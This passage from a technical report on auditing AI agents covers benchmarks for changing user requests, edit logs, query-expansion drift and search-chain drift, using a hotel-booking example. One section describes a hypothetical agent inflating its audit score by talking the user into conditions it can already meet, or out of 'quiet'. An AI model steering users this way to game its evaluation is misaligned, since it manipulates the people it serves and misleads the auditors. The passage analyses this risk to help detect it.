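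The work on inherited drift suggests another reason to keep it. Several models that resisted direct pressure still drifted when given a transcript in which another agent had already drifted. A model judge that reads a whole session and infers what the user wanted by the end might be similarly influenced, for instance if the agent had repeatedly described €175 as within budget. Menon and colleagues tested agents, not judges, so this is only a plausible risk. An auditor could reduce it by having the judge extract the opening conditions before it reads any of the agent's messages.

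The agent can influence even the opening request, since a returning user may have learned from earlier sessions what the agent is good at finding. The request is also incomplete when users don't yet know what they want. It therefore works better as a list of things to check than as a standard for the final score. In the hotel search, it gives the auditor three mismatches to look up in the log.

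## Recording edits and scoring against the current request

An auditor can look up a mismatch quickly with an edit log, which records each addition, deletion or replacement in the request, along with its turn and origin. Applying the edits in order to the opening request gives the current request at any point in the session. The auditor can then compare each action with what the user was asking for at the time. For example, a search for single-bed rooms is an error only if it comes after the user mentions the sister.

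### Replaying the log

Zhang and colleagues, in *When Users Change Their Minds*, treat a request as a set of separate conditions, G, which the user can change in three ways:

- Add(g): Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ ∪ {g}
- Delete(g): Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ ∖ {g}
- Replace(g, g′): Gₜ₊₁ = (Gₜ ∖ {g}) ∪ {g′}

A replacement produces the same set as a deletion followed by an addition, but logging it as a single edit shows the auditor that €175 replaced €150.

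The hotel request starts with four conditions. Change 1 is Add(two beds), and change 2 is Replace(walking distance, short metro ride acceptable). Change 3 consists of two edits, Add(breakfast) and Replace(at most €150, €175). Change 4 has no entry because the agent altered its own queries without any change to the user's request. Replaying the log gives six conditions, which still include "quiet".

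The auditor has to decide what counts as one condition, because any score that counts conditions depends on that choice. For most of their tasks, Zhang and colleagues treat a piece of a request as a single condition if changing it changes the required answer or action. *Beyond Oracle Communication*, by Zhang, Chao and colleagues, uses a more rigid form, in which each condition has a slot, an operator and a value (price, at most, €150). "Three nights" could be one condition, or two if the auditor records the arrival and departure dates separately.

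The auditor also has to decide what counts as an edit. A user who leaves "quiet" out of one message hasn't made an edit, and neither has a user who considers a change and then rejects it. Language models often treat the rejected change as an edit anyway. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 414 tasks in tool use, programming, database queries and school mathematics. In one task, a user working out the price of four bags considers buying two instead, then either adopts the idea or drops it.

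Eight models averaged 55.4% accuracy when the user revealed the task over several messages and never discussed a change. Accuracy fell to 49.9% when the user considered a change and adopted it, and to 47.4% when the user considered a change and dropped it, which left the task unchanged. Two neutral clarifications in place of that discussion lowered accuracy to 51.0%, so the extra conversation explains most of the loss after an adopted change and about half of the loss after a dropped one. The new errors often contained the rejected or replaced value. A model that builds an edit log from a transcript might similarly record a balcony as a condition because the user once wondered about having one.

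### Testing whether agents follow the edits

*When Users Change Their Minds* introduces IntentFlux, a benchmark for stale-goal error, which the paper calls "intent drift". The researchers take a task that software can grade, such as a programming problem, and split it into conditions. A simulated user reaches those conditions indirectly, mentioning variants and decoys along the way. Variants are plausible values that the user later replaces, such as a different programming language, and decoys are plausible conditions that the user later withdraws. The researchers keep a decoy only if obeying it would change the grade. They know the final request because they planned the edits, and the task's original grader scores the agent's last answer against it.

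Each model attempts the same tasks in a clean condition, with the final request in one message, and in conditions where the request evolves. The easy, medium and hard versions allow up to one, three and five variants for each part of the request, and the same numbers of decoys overall. The intent-drift gap compares the shares of tasks that a model gets fully right:

Gap = share fully correct (clean) − share fully correct (evolving)

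| Model | Clean | Easy | Medium | Hard | Gap (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 | 0.408 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 | 0.384 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 | 0.368 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 | 0.344 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 | 0.384 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 | 0.392 |
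| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 | 0.448 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 | 0.360 |

In the hard condition, the gap ranged from 0.344 for GLM 5.2 to 0.448 for Qwen3.6 Plus, which had the best clean score of the eight models. Hard conversations were also much longer than easy ones (an average of 37 turns against 13 in a calibration run), so the models might have struggled with length. To test this, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B the final request in the first message, then added uneventful confirmations until the conversation was as long as the evolving one. Its average score, including partial credit, was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 with the padded conversation and 0.469 when the request evolved. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the overall loss, although it might in the mathematics problems, where the padded and evolving conversations both scored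 0.667.

This control doesn't isolate stale-goal errors, because it presents the whole request at once, while an evolving conversation spreads it over several messages. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, spreading a task over several messages cut accuracy from 91.7% to 55.4% even without any revision. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents often dropped conditions that the user had deleted, and that a common failure in tool-use tasks was putting the new value in the wrong field. An auditor who finds a wrong action after a revision should therefore check whether it matches the old condition before calling it a stale-goal error.

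Models also have trouble with changing requests in other tests. Nine models passed between 42.86% and 59.59% of the 490 scenarios in *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). They were good at keeping several constraints in force but considerably less reliable when the user's goal shifted.

### Giving the agent a list of current conditions

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the errors with StateForge, a system that keeps roughly what an edit log would yield once all its edits were applied. After each user message, a tracking model updates a list of the conditions still in force and removes conclusions that depended on a condition the user has withdrawn. StateForge then places the list just before the user's latest message, and the main model answers from both the list and the earlier conversation.

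On medium-difficulty conversations, this raised Qwen3.5-122B's average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Two existing methods of compressing a long conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392, perhaps because a summary can keep both an old value and its replacement. When the researchers supplied the true final request instead of the tracker's estimate, the score rose to 0.549. The tracker's mistakes therefore lowered the score, but even with the true request, the model scored far below the 0.778 it achieved with a single message.

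It is less clear that StateForge's particular design matters. In a rerun, a plain recap with the same computing budget scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference well within the margin of error. The rerun score for StateForge was also lower than the original 0.467, so comparisons are only meaningful within one experiment. A separate test on 100 interactive tasks suggests that almost any accurate restatement helps. The model scored 0.697 with a clean request and 0.594 with an evolving one, but 0.720 if the simulated user restated the final request before the end. (It satisfied only 19% of the tasks completely in all three cases.)

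These results are also a reason to be careful with model judges. If the old conversation interferes even when the model has the correct list, a judge may do better with only the replayed conditions and the action to score. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments didn't test judges.

### Announced and unannounced changes

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests an easier kind of change. Each of its 315 customer-service tasks lists the customer's goals in advance, and a simulated customer works through the list, often announcing each move to a new goal. In one task, the customer asks a bank to unlock a card and then asks to dispute a charge. The second goal does not cancel the first, so the agent does not have to discard an earlier request.

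Rana and colleagues count the turns until the agent acknowledges the new goal, calls a relevant tool and achieves the goal. If the customer changes goal at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the counts are 2, 3 and 5. They count the agent as having recovered if it acknowledges the change and doesn't transfer the customer to a human. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%, but Claude had the higher task score (69.9% against 59.5%). An auditor shouldn't take "Sure, I'll look for two beds" as evidence that the agent looked for them.

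The Drift-Bench++ benchmark in *Beyond Oracle Communication* simulates users who change their minds without fully announcing it. Zhang, Chao and colleagues built it from a simulated online shop and simulated retail and airline service desks. For each task, they made an intent graph, which links requests that software can grade by the changes that lead from one to another. A user who wants black wide-leg jeans in a particular size for under $20 might add faux fur (refinement), drop the size (relaxation), switch to grey (substitution) or move to a different jeans task (pivot). These labels describe an edit's form rather than its effect, so raising a hotel budget from €150 to €175 would be a substitution, although most people would say the user had relaxed the limit.

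The simulated users also have limited patience. Each starts with about ten units, depending on personality. A question uses up two units and a rejected proposal uses up four, while using tools takes none. Once too little patience is left for another question, the agent has to commit to its best answer.

When the user's patience falls to a set level, the user's goal changes 60% of the time. A question from the agent can also trigger a change if it touches on something the user might revise, with a probability between 10% and 80% depending on the user's personality. The benchmark picks the new request at random from the valid alternatives, so the agent can't steer the user towards an easy one. A change triggered by a question uses up one of the scheduled opportunities for change, so asking more questions doesn't raise the maximum number of changes.

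Two of the benchmark's measures are especially relevant to an audit. Post-shift success is the average score in episodes where a change altered the correct answer. Staleness is the share of failures after such a change in which the agent's final answer would have been correct under the user's previous request. Staleness is close to a direct test for stale-goal errors, and an auditor with an edit log can run the same test by rescoring a failed action against the previous version of the request.

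For a simple agent that asked questions when unsure, staleness was 8% in the shop, 41% at the airline desk and 72% at the retail desk. At the retail desk, goal changes also reduced the agent's overall success rate from 87% to 68%.

Staleness can mislead an auditor comparing agents because it is measured only among failures. A retail agent that could not ask questions had lower staleness (66%) than one that asked, but after the shift it succeeded in only 33% of episodes, against 56% for the agent that asked. Combining staleness with the success rate suggests that stale-goal errors affected roughly 44% of its post-shift episodes, compared with 32% for the agent that asked.

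These problems also occur outside simulations. In the same paper, two language models from different families judged production sessions with at least two user messages. Nearly a quarter of the sessions on which the judges agreed were misaligned, and the mismatches included all four kinds of change in the intent graphs. Misaligned sessions needed more tool calls and received lower scores on average. The misalignment may not have caused the extra work, since harder tasks could produce both.

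### Which earlier steps survive an edit

An edit can make some of the agent's earlier work obsolete. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has searched for hotels and filtered them by location and then by rating.

| What the user does next | Type of edit | What happens to the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for reviews as well | Addition | All three stay valid, and the agent adds a step |
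| Gives up on fancy hotels | Deletion | The agent drops the rating filter and ranks the wider set of hotels |
| Asks to be near the airport instead | Replacement | The location filter and everything after it become obsolete |

The replacement is the easiest to mishandle. The user hasn't changed anything about ratings, but the rating filter worked on a list of hotels in the wrong part of town. Chowdhury's rule is to keep a step only if neither it nor any step supplying its input depended on a condition the user changed. Applying this rule requires a record of the conditions the agent used at each step.

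Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule can always get this right by looking at each step on its own. Suppose the same rating filter receives its list from a location filter in one plan and from a step unrelated to location in another. A rule that uses only information about the rating filter must treat both plans alike. Keeping the filter's result reuses obsolete work in the first plan, while discarding it wastes good work in the second.

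In 1,080 travel-planning tests, an agent following the rule always met the revised request and spent 43% less than one that started again. Reusing everything was correct in only 67% of cases. GPT-4o achieved 44% of the possible savings when it judged one step at a time. It achieved 90% when it only had to classify the user's edit and ordinary software worked out the consequences, even though the researcher had worded the edits indirectly. An auditor could divide the work the same way. However, the evidence comes from invented revisions and a few models, and real users' edits may be harder to classify.

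The rule also depends on a complete record. In the hotel session, the prices the agent had already collected may have been for rooms with one bed, even though adding "two beds" seems to leave the earlier searches valid. Where the record might be incomplete, Chowdhury suggests treating a step as if it depended on every condition, which is safe but repeats some work unnecessarily. Other steps, such as a non-refundable booking, can't be undone.

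Obsolete work can also be invisible in the final result. After the user accepted a metro ride, the agent could have kept choosing from its old list of hotels within walking distance. Any hotel on that list would still have met the user's location condition, but the agent would have missed cheaper ones further away.

### The hotel booking scores 5/6

Scored against the current request, with every edit the user made or accepted, the booking meets five of the six conditions.

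| Current condition | Where it came from | What the agent booked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nights | Opening request | Three nights | 1 |
| Quiet | Opening request | A noisy room | 0 |
| Two beds | Change 1 | Two beds | 1 |
| Short metro ride acceptable | Change 2, replacing walking distance | A metro ride away | 1 |
| Breakfast | Change 3 | Breakfast included | 1 |
| €175 a night | Change 3, replacing €150 | €175 a night | 1 |

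This is a fairer account than the 1/4 from the fixed-reference audit. The auditor no longer counts the metro ride as a fault, and the agent gets credit for the sister's bed. The only remaining failure is the condition the agent dropped without telling the user.

But the score covers only the booking. If the agent had stopped searching for quiet rooms but happened to book one, it would still have scored 6/6. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for web agents whose users revise their goals, links each condition to a specific revision and checks it against the agent's steps as well as its final response. An auditor who did this would compare every query with the current request at that turn, and would find "quiet" missing whichever room the agent booked.

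### When the agent caused the edit

Two of the five points are for breakfast and the €175 price, both of which the agent suggested. Without breakfast in the request, the booking would have scored 4/5, so the agent raised its score from 80% to 83% by persuading the user to want something it could already supply. If it had also talked the user into wanting late checkout and a minibar, and booked a room with both, it would have scored 7/8. If it had convinced the user that noise didn't matter, the log would record a deletion and the same noisy room would score 5/5.

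An agent can't do this in IntentFlux or AgentChangeBench, because the researchers decide on the edits before the conversation starts. This makes the final request a safe standard in those tests, much as a fixed goal was in the investment experiments. Drift-Bench++ is closer to real sessions in this respect, and one of its published examples shows how the score can fail to reflect the agent's influence.

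In that example, a simulated shopper wants natural hair extensions of a certain length for under $120. The agent asks what "natural" means and how much the shopper can spend. Its question triggers a change, and the shopper now also wants quality materials but doesn't say so. Before the final purchase, a scheduled change removes that condition and "natural hair". The benchmark then gives the purchase a full score of 1.000, as it would have if the shopper had wanted the final version from the start. The agent gained nothing here, because the later change cancelled the condition its question had added. But the score doesn't record the question's effect, and Zhang, Chao and colleagues can identify the trigger only because their software produced the change.

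Choosing new requests at random also keeps the agent from influencing them in the benchmark, a protection that real sessions lack. A hotel agent can ask whether the user would like breakfast because the room it is trying to sell includes it. If the user says yes, breakfast becomes a condition like any other. Replaying the log gives the same six conditions whether the user or the agent first suggested breakfast, so to tell these cases apart, an auditor also needs to know the origin of each edit.

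## Query drift from automatic query expansion

Query drift is the loss of the user's meaning when a system rewrites or expands a query. Search software often adds words to a query and changes how much each word counts, which can displace a condition that the user set. The hotel agent's queries may have lost "quiet" this way, without anyone deciding to drop it.

Systems expand queries because people and documents often use different words for the same thing. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models*, give the example of "heart attack", which medical texts may call "myocardial infarction". A hotel might also advertise soundproofed windows without using the word "quiet". BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, won't rank that hotel higher in a search for "quiet" unless the user or the system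 adds "soundproofed" to the query. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat every added word as a fault.

### Pseudo-relevance feedback

One long-established method takes the extra words from search results. In ordinary relevance feedback, the user marks the good results and the system borrows words from them. Pseudo-relevance feedback leaves out the user:

1. The system searches with the original query.
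2. It assumes that the top few documents are relevant.
3. It finds the words that are prominent in those documents.
4. It combines them with the original query and searches again.

*Pseudo relevance feedback* (Cambridge University Press, 2008), part of a textbook on information retrieval, reports that the method mostly works but can cause query drift. If someone searches for copper mines and the top documents are all about mines in Chile, the expanded query may move towards documents about Chile.

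RM3, a widely used version, gives each word t this weight in the expanded query:

P_RM3(t) = λ · P(t|q) + (1 − λ) · P(t|R)

Here P(t|q) is the word's share of the original query, P(t|R) is its share of the feedback documents, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much the original query counts. Otero and Parapar (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, give the formula for the second share:

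P(t|R) ∝ Σ_d P(d) · P(t|d) · Π_w P(w|d)

The sum covers the feedback documents d, and the product covers the words w in the query. Each document contributes its own words, and documents that match the query better count for more. P(d) is usually the same for every document, so it has no effect.

Suppose the hotel agent searches for "quiet hotel Lisbon", the top results are mostly about rooftop bars, and λ is 0.4 (an invented value).

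| Word | Original query | Feedback documents | Expanded query |
|---|---|---|---|
| hotel | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Lisbon | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| rooftop | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| quiet | 0.33 | 0 | 0.13 |
| bar | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The weight for "rooftop" is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18, and for "quiet" it is 0.4 × 0.33 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.13, so a word the user never typed now outweighs one they did. If the system kept only the three heaviest words, it would search for "hotel Lisbon rooftop", which is close to the silent change in the hotel session. Systems usually keep more words than that (Otero and Parapar tried between 5 and 30), but real documents also contain many more words that could outweigh "quiet".

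In this example, "quiet" outweighs "rooftop" only if λ is above about 0.47. A high λ keeps more weight on the user's words but gives up much of the benefit of expansion, and no single value suits every collection. Otero and Parapar tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose one separately for each method and dataset. Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand (2026), in *When More Reformulations Hurt*, used 0.3 in their experiments, which would make "rooftop" count more than twice as much as "quiet".

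### Expansion by language models

A language model can add words to a query without looking at any documents. It might write a hypothetical passage that answers the query, as in Query2Doc and HyDE, rephrase the query, or list related keywords. Some methods generate several variants and combine them. For example, GenQREnsemble prompts the model with ten wordings of the same instruction and merges the resulting keywords.

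For the query "quiet hotel Lisbon", a model might describe a peaceful guesthouse with thick walls and a courtyard. Adding "courtyard" to the query could help, but if the model also makes up a name for the guesthouse, that name goes into the query too.

*LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the model doesn't know the answer. It uses nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten. Hypothetical passages from Llama 3 8B raised BM25's score from 0.201 to 0.241 on web queries the model could answer, but lowered it from 0.272 to 0.261 on those it couldn't. Wrong names seem to be especially harmful because search systems give proper nouns a lot of weight. Rephrasing the query instead left the score for unfamiliar queries unchanged, presumably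 because it requires less knowledge.

A separate problem is that the model tends to expand the most popular meaning of an ambiguous query. If a user is looking for a hotel in Lisbon, Maine, the model could add the names of neighbourhoods in Lisbon, Portugal. In one set of web queries, adding keywords reduced the share of relevant documents that BM25 found in its top 100 by 17.4 percentage points for highly ambiguous queries and 4.6 points for the others. The pattern was less clear in one of the other two datasets. Newer models have more stored knowledge than the ones in these experiments, but it still won't include a hotel that opened after their training.

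In *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026) counted the added terms that had no support in any document human assessors had judged relevant. Query2Doc added an average of 43.0 terms per query, of which 27.8 were unsupported. HyDE added 87.2, of which 57.5 were unsupported. Their filter reduced unsupported terms to fewer than five, but this made little difference to the ranking. Across four collections, nDCG@10 was 0.403 with the filter, 0.411 with Query2Doc and 0.399 with HyDE. Many unsupported terms are probably harmless, so an auditor who measured drift by counting them would overestimate it.

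An expansion's effect also depends on the search engine. In one test set, Query2Doc raised BM25's score from 0.506 to 0.632 but lowered the score of SPLADE, a neural search model, from 0.731 to 0.585. SPLADE already adds related words of its own, so it has less to gain from extra ones. Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on nine datasets in *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* and found that gains with word-matching search often shrank or reversed with neural search. Larger language models weren't consistently better at expansion. A developer's published improvement is therefore weak evidence of how the same method affected a particular session on a different engine.

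### Other kinds of expansion

The survey by Li and colleagues covers a much wider range of methods, which differ in where the added material comes from and how it can go wrong.

| Type of expansion | What the system does | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Adds words from top results, a thesaurus or past queries | Noisy or overly general words |
| Vector-based | Adjusts the query's embedding using the top results | A poor first search |
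| Selection | Uses a language model to choose words or passages from a set of candidates | Useful words may not be among the candidates |
| Free generation | Writes new text from the model's stored knowledge | Unsupported additions and drift |
| Grounded generation | Writes new text based on retrieved documents | Errors and bias in those documents |
| Multi-round | Alternates between searching and rewriting | High cost, and errors that build up |
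| Knowledge graph | Adds facts from a database of linked entities | Wrong links and missing entries |

According to Li and colleagues, none of these approaches eliminates drift. Vector-based methods are particularly hard to audit because they may add no words to the query. One of them averages the embeddings of the top documents and mixes the result with the query's embedding, much as RM3 does with words. The log would still contain "quiet hotel Lisbon" even if the engine was searching for something closer to a rooftop bar.

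Some expansions also serve purposes other than capturing what the user meant. One method picks extra words from things the user has clicked on or read before, so "rooftop" might come from pages the user read for last year's holiday. Another writes expansions that give more exposure to groups that had little in the first ranking. The shopping site Taobao tested a rewriting system for 14 days and reported gains in sales and clicks, but those gains don't show that shoppers found what they originally asked for.

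### Three ways to reduce drift

Several remedies published in 2026 use a model to check search results against the original query. The simplest filters the documents used for pseudo-relevance feedback. Otero and Parapar ran a first search, used a model to classify each of the top documents as relevant or not relevant to the query, and applied RM3 only to those classified as relevant. The model did not generate any expansion text, so every word added to the query still came from a real document.

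They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a search finds more of the relevant documents and ranks them nearer the top. The table gives the results for two of their four test collections.

| Method | ROBUST04 | WT10G |
|---|---|---|
| RM3 without a filter | 0.200 | 0.159 |
| RM3, filtered by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.214 | 0.172 |
| RM3, filtered by MonoT5, a model trained to judge relevance | 0.232 | 0.204 |
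| RM3, filtered by Llama with a fuller description of the need | 0.239 | 0.212 |
| RM3 with a perfect filter | 0.275 | 0.283 |

The fuller description was the guidance human assessors use to decide what is relevant. Only the filter used it, while RM3 still worked from the short query, so the gain came from better judgements about the documents. Otero and Parapar also observed that far fewer queries did worse than the baseline, though they don't give the figures.

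In the hotel search, a judge given only "hotel Lisbon" has no basis for rejecting a hotel with a loud rooftop bar, but a judge given the whole request does. Suppose it rejects those hotels, and the remaining documents give "hotel" a weight of 0.40, "Lisbon" 0.30, "quiet" 0.20 and "courtyard" 0.10. With λ still at 0.4, the weight of "quiet" in the expanded query rises from 0.13 to 0.25, and "rooftop" disappears. But a filter can only remove documents, so if the first search finds no page that mentions noise, the feedback still adds no weight to "quiet".

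ReformIR, the system that Venktesh V and colleagues propose, deals with multiple rewritten queries. A language model writes several reformulations, normally five, and BM25 retrieves up to 100 documents for each. The system then estimates how relevant each document d is:

s(d) = w · x_d

The list x_d contains the document's BM25 score for each reformulation and for the original query, plus an RM3 score based on documents already judged relevant. The weights w start random. ReformIR sends the most promising documents in small batches to MonoT5, which scores them against the original query. ReformIR then adjusts the weights to bring its estimates closer to those scores. A reformulation that keeps finding irrelevant documents loses influence. The process stops after MonoT5 has scored 50 or 100 documents.

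On one set of web queries, the plain query found 24.2% of the relevant documents within the top 50. With reformulations from an existing method called GenQR, this fell to 22.4%, and adding ReformIR raised it to 29.9%. In another test, as the number of reformulations increased from 3 to 50, GenQR's results gradually got worse and at 50 were below those for the plain query, while ReformIR's stayed high and stable.

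Venktesh V and colleagues plausibly attribute the decline to drift, but they measured how many relevant documents the system found, not whether each reformulation kept the user's meaning. In one clear example of drift, a user wanted to know the ingredients of Supartz injections, and one of the generated questions asked what the ingredients were for. ReformIR gave that question a low weight and found 36% of the relevant documents, compared with 26% for the ordinary version of the method. An auditor could use such weights to see which reformulations most influenced a search.

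*ADORE* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) repeats the check over several rounds. In each round, a language model writes five short passages, BM25 searches with the query and the passages, and a second model role, the assessor, grades any new documents in the top ten from 0 to 3 against the original query. In the next round, the writer's instructions are to reuse distinctive words from documents graded 2 or 3 and to avoid those from documents graded 0 or 1. The prompt labels a grade of 1 "intent-drifted". The process ends after five rounds, or earlier if every result gets the top grade or the results stop changing.

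ADORE averaged an nDCG@10 of 0.554 on five datasets covering subjects such as science, finance and news, compared with 0.445 for BM25 and 0.535 for the best earlier expansion method. Plain RM3 scored 0.433, slightly worse than BM25 without expansion. On seven sets of harder questions that require reasoning, ADORE scored 0.379 and BM25 0.170.

Most of the improvement from feedback came in the second and third rounds, but checking against the original query didn't always help. On earth science questions, the score fell from 0.521 after the first round, before the writer had received any feedback, to 0.490 after the fifth. Scores varied widely between questions, so some of this drop may be noise, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a search stayed on course just because the system checked it against the original query.

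### When the user changes the request

All three remedies use the original query as an anchor, a fixed statement of the user's need that a model judges the results against. This makes sense for a single search. The tests used queries with fixed relevance judgements, so no user changed their mind partway through.

In the hotel session, the user gave up walking distance for a short metro ride, so the same anchor would work against them. If ADORE still judged results against the opening request, its assessor could give hotels near a metro station a 1, and the writer would then be told to avoid the vocabulary in those results. ReformIR would reduce the weight of a reformulation such as "hotel near metro station" because MonoT5 would give its results low scores. The filter would discard the pages that could supply useful words about the metro. A mechanism for preventing drift would then cause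 a stale-goal error, and the more effective it was, the harder it would be for the user to change the search.

The anchor therefore has to be the current request, and the system should discard judgements that depended on the old condition. ADORE grades each document only once because its relevance to a fixed query won't change. After the user revises the request, a hotel that was graded low for being too far away needs a new grade. ReformIR's weights are also outdated then, because it learned them from scores for the old request.

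Users often don't repeat conditions that still apply, so the latest message can't stand in for the current request. Li and colleagues note that many conversational search systems give priority to recent messages so that old context doesn't dominate. These systems risk losing conditions that still apply.

The agent's first query isn't a reliable reference point either. If the agent had already shortened the request to "hotel Lisbon", any of these systems could follow that query perfectly and still ignore the user's word "quiet". Drift can build up the same way over many agent-written queries, even if each is a reasonable expansion of the one before.

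### What the audit needs to log

To detect query drift, an auditor needs the user's words, the expanded query and the documents used to expand it. The expanded query should include term weights, because an added word like "rooftop" can outweigh the user's "quiet" even when both are in the query. Vector-based expansion may add no new words, so the log should show which documents changed the embedding and how much each one counted.

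The documents help the auditor trace where an added word came from. If "rooftop" appears throughout the top results, pseudo-relevance feedback probably introduced it. If it appears only in a hypothetical passage, it came from the language model, and the auditor needs that passage too. A personalised system should record which past click or purchase supplied the word. Li and colleagues recommend attaching this kind of evidence to expansions and recording the prompts, model versions and generation settings, so that developers can compare versions and undo changes.

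The auditor can then test whether the expansion mattered by rerunning the search without "rooftop", or with the original weight on "quiet". If the same hotels come back in the same order, the expansion made no difference. If several quiet hotels move to the top, the expansion probably hid them from the user. Li and colleagues suggest similar tests for deciding whether to accept an expansion. Hotel prices and availability change daily, so a test run weeks later is reliable only if someone saved the original listings.

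Sometimes the expansion happens where the auditor can't see it. The agent might send "quiet hotel Lisbon" to a booking site whose search engine adds "rooftop bar". The agent's log would then contain the correct query and strange results. The auditor shouldn't record this as a silent change by the agent, because the agent didn't alter the query. But the agent would still be responsible for booking a noisy room if the listing or its reviews mentioned the noise.

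## Drift across an agent's own chain of searches

Query expansion changes one query at a time, but an agent can also lose a condition over a series of queries that it writes itself. It searches, reads the results, works out what it still needs to know and writes the next query. It may do this dozens of times before the user sends another message. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, write the process as a history:

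H = (τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τ_T, a_T)

Here τ is the agent's reasoning at each step, a is its action (usually a query) and o is the result. The last action, a_T, is the agent's answer, so no result follows it. The agent bases its reasoning and each new query on the history so far, or on a summary of it, so one misleading result can influence every later query.

Suppose the hotel agent searches for "quiet hotel two beds" and the best-reviewed result has a rooftop bar. That hotel is full, so the agent looks for similar hotels, and then for "hotel rooftop bar two beds". Each query follows sensibly from the previous results, but the agent has replaced the user's "quiet" with a feature of one hotel.

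### Persistent search drift

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BOUND*, call this persistent search drift. The search departs from its original target or drops a key constraint, and later decisions reinforce the departure even though the queries seem reasonable. Their example is a question about Einstein, which refers to an award and to a city connected with Einstein's university studies. The search can go wrong in three ways:

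- **Wrong-anchor drift:** A related name from the results replaces the target. The agent reads about Philipp Lenard, another physicist who worked on the photoelectric effect, and starts researching Lenard instead.
- **Constraint drift:** The agent drops the year of the award or the reason for it.
- **Local-topic drift:** The agent explores the history of the photoelectric effect and never gets to the city.

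A wrong anchor is easy to miss because the new queries are still about a physicist and the right branch of physics. Dropping "quiet" from the hotel search is constraint drift.

To train a model to avoid these errors, Niu and colleagues have a stronger "teacher" model write a search-state brief at each step. The brief has five fields. This is how one might look for the hotel search after the rooftop query:

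| Field | Invented entry for the hotel search |
|---|---|
| Original search target | A hotel room for the user and a sister |
| Key constraints | Three nights; quiet; two beds; breakfast; €175 a night; at most a short metro ride away |
| Confirmed evidence | One hotel on the metro line has a suitable room at €175 |
| Missing information | Whether the room is quiet |
| Drift status | Drifted: the latest query omits "quiet" and asks for a rooftop bar |

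The training works as follows:

1. A small "student" model, Qwen3-4B, tries to answer a question by searching.
2. At each step, the teacher writes a brief from the question, the earlier actions and the evidence available at that point.
3. The teacher judges whether the student's next step contains a specific error, without seeing what the step led to.
4. If the student's final answer was wrong and the teacher can offer a reliable correction, the correction and the faulty step form a training pair. Sensible steps in a failed search produce no pair.
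5. If the final answer was right, the pair contrasts the first well-supported answer with an unnecessary further search.
6. Training on the pairs makes the student more likely to choose the better option in each.

This produced 2,424 pairs from 983 questions. The student's input never includes the briefs, so it has to learn to track the target without them.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 29.6%. Training the same model to imitate the teacher's complete searches reached 24.8%. When Niu and colleagues removed the brief but kept the rest of the method, accuracy was 21.2%. The trained model also scored highest on five of six other datasets, although larger research agents still did better on BrowseComp-Plus.

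These scores measure correct answers, so they are indirect evidence about drift, and some of the gain may come from learning when to stop. A small manual check of 50 search states is more relevant to an audit. Thirteen of the states had drifted or were at risk of drifting. Without the brief, the teacher flagged 12 of these and wrongly flagged four of the 37 sound states. With the brief, it flagged 11 and wrongly flagged one. All 50 briefs preserved the target and the key constraints.

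An auditor could have a model write similar briefs from a session log, taking the target and constraints from the current request. The auditor should also judge each step by what the agent knew at the time, because a query that led to a noisy hotel may have been reasonable when the agent wrote it.

Another experiment suggests that restoring the right query may not be enough to correct a search that has drifted. When the student changes direction, the software removes passages from the previous search that have little to do with the new query. Without this filter, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 26.0%, perhaps because the old passages drew the model back to the abandoned topic.

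### What agents do between queries

In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied how agents search outside such experiments. They analysed 14.44 million requests made from June to December 2025 to DeepResearchGym, a search service that outside agents can use. Software grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions, nearly half of which had only one query. In the longer sessions, 89% of the gaps between queries were under a minute, which leaves a user little time to notice drift.

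A language model labelled a sample of sessions with two to ten queries. It classed 88.64% as fact-seeking, 7.41% as reasoning (such as comparisons or planning) and 3.96% as looking for instructions. It also labelled each move from one query to the next.

| Move | Share of moves | Example from the log | Overlap in results | New words found in earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | 21.8% | "Recent climate data Durban" becomes "Average temperature in Durban 2025" | 22.6% | 78.4% |
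| Broadening | 9.0% | "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship" becomes "Hitler's dictatorship" | 23.5% | 53.0% |
| Exploring a related aspect | 37.1% | "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels" becomes "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels" | 7.4% | 69.6% |
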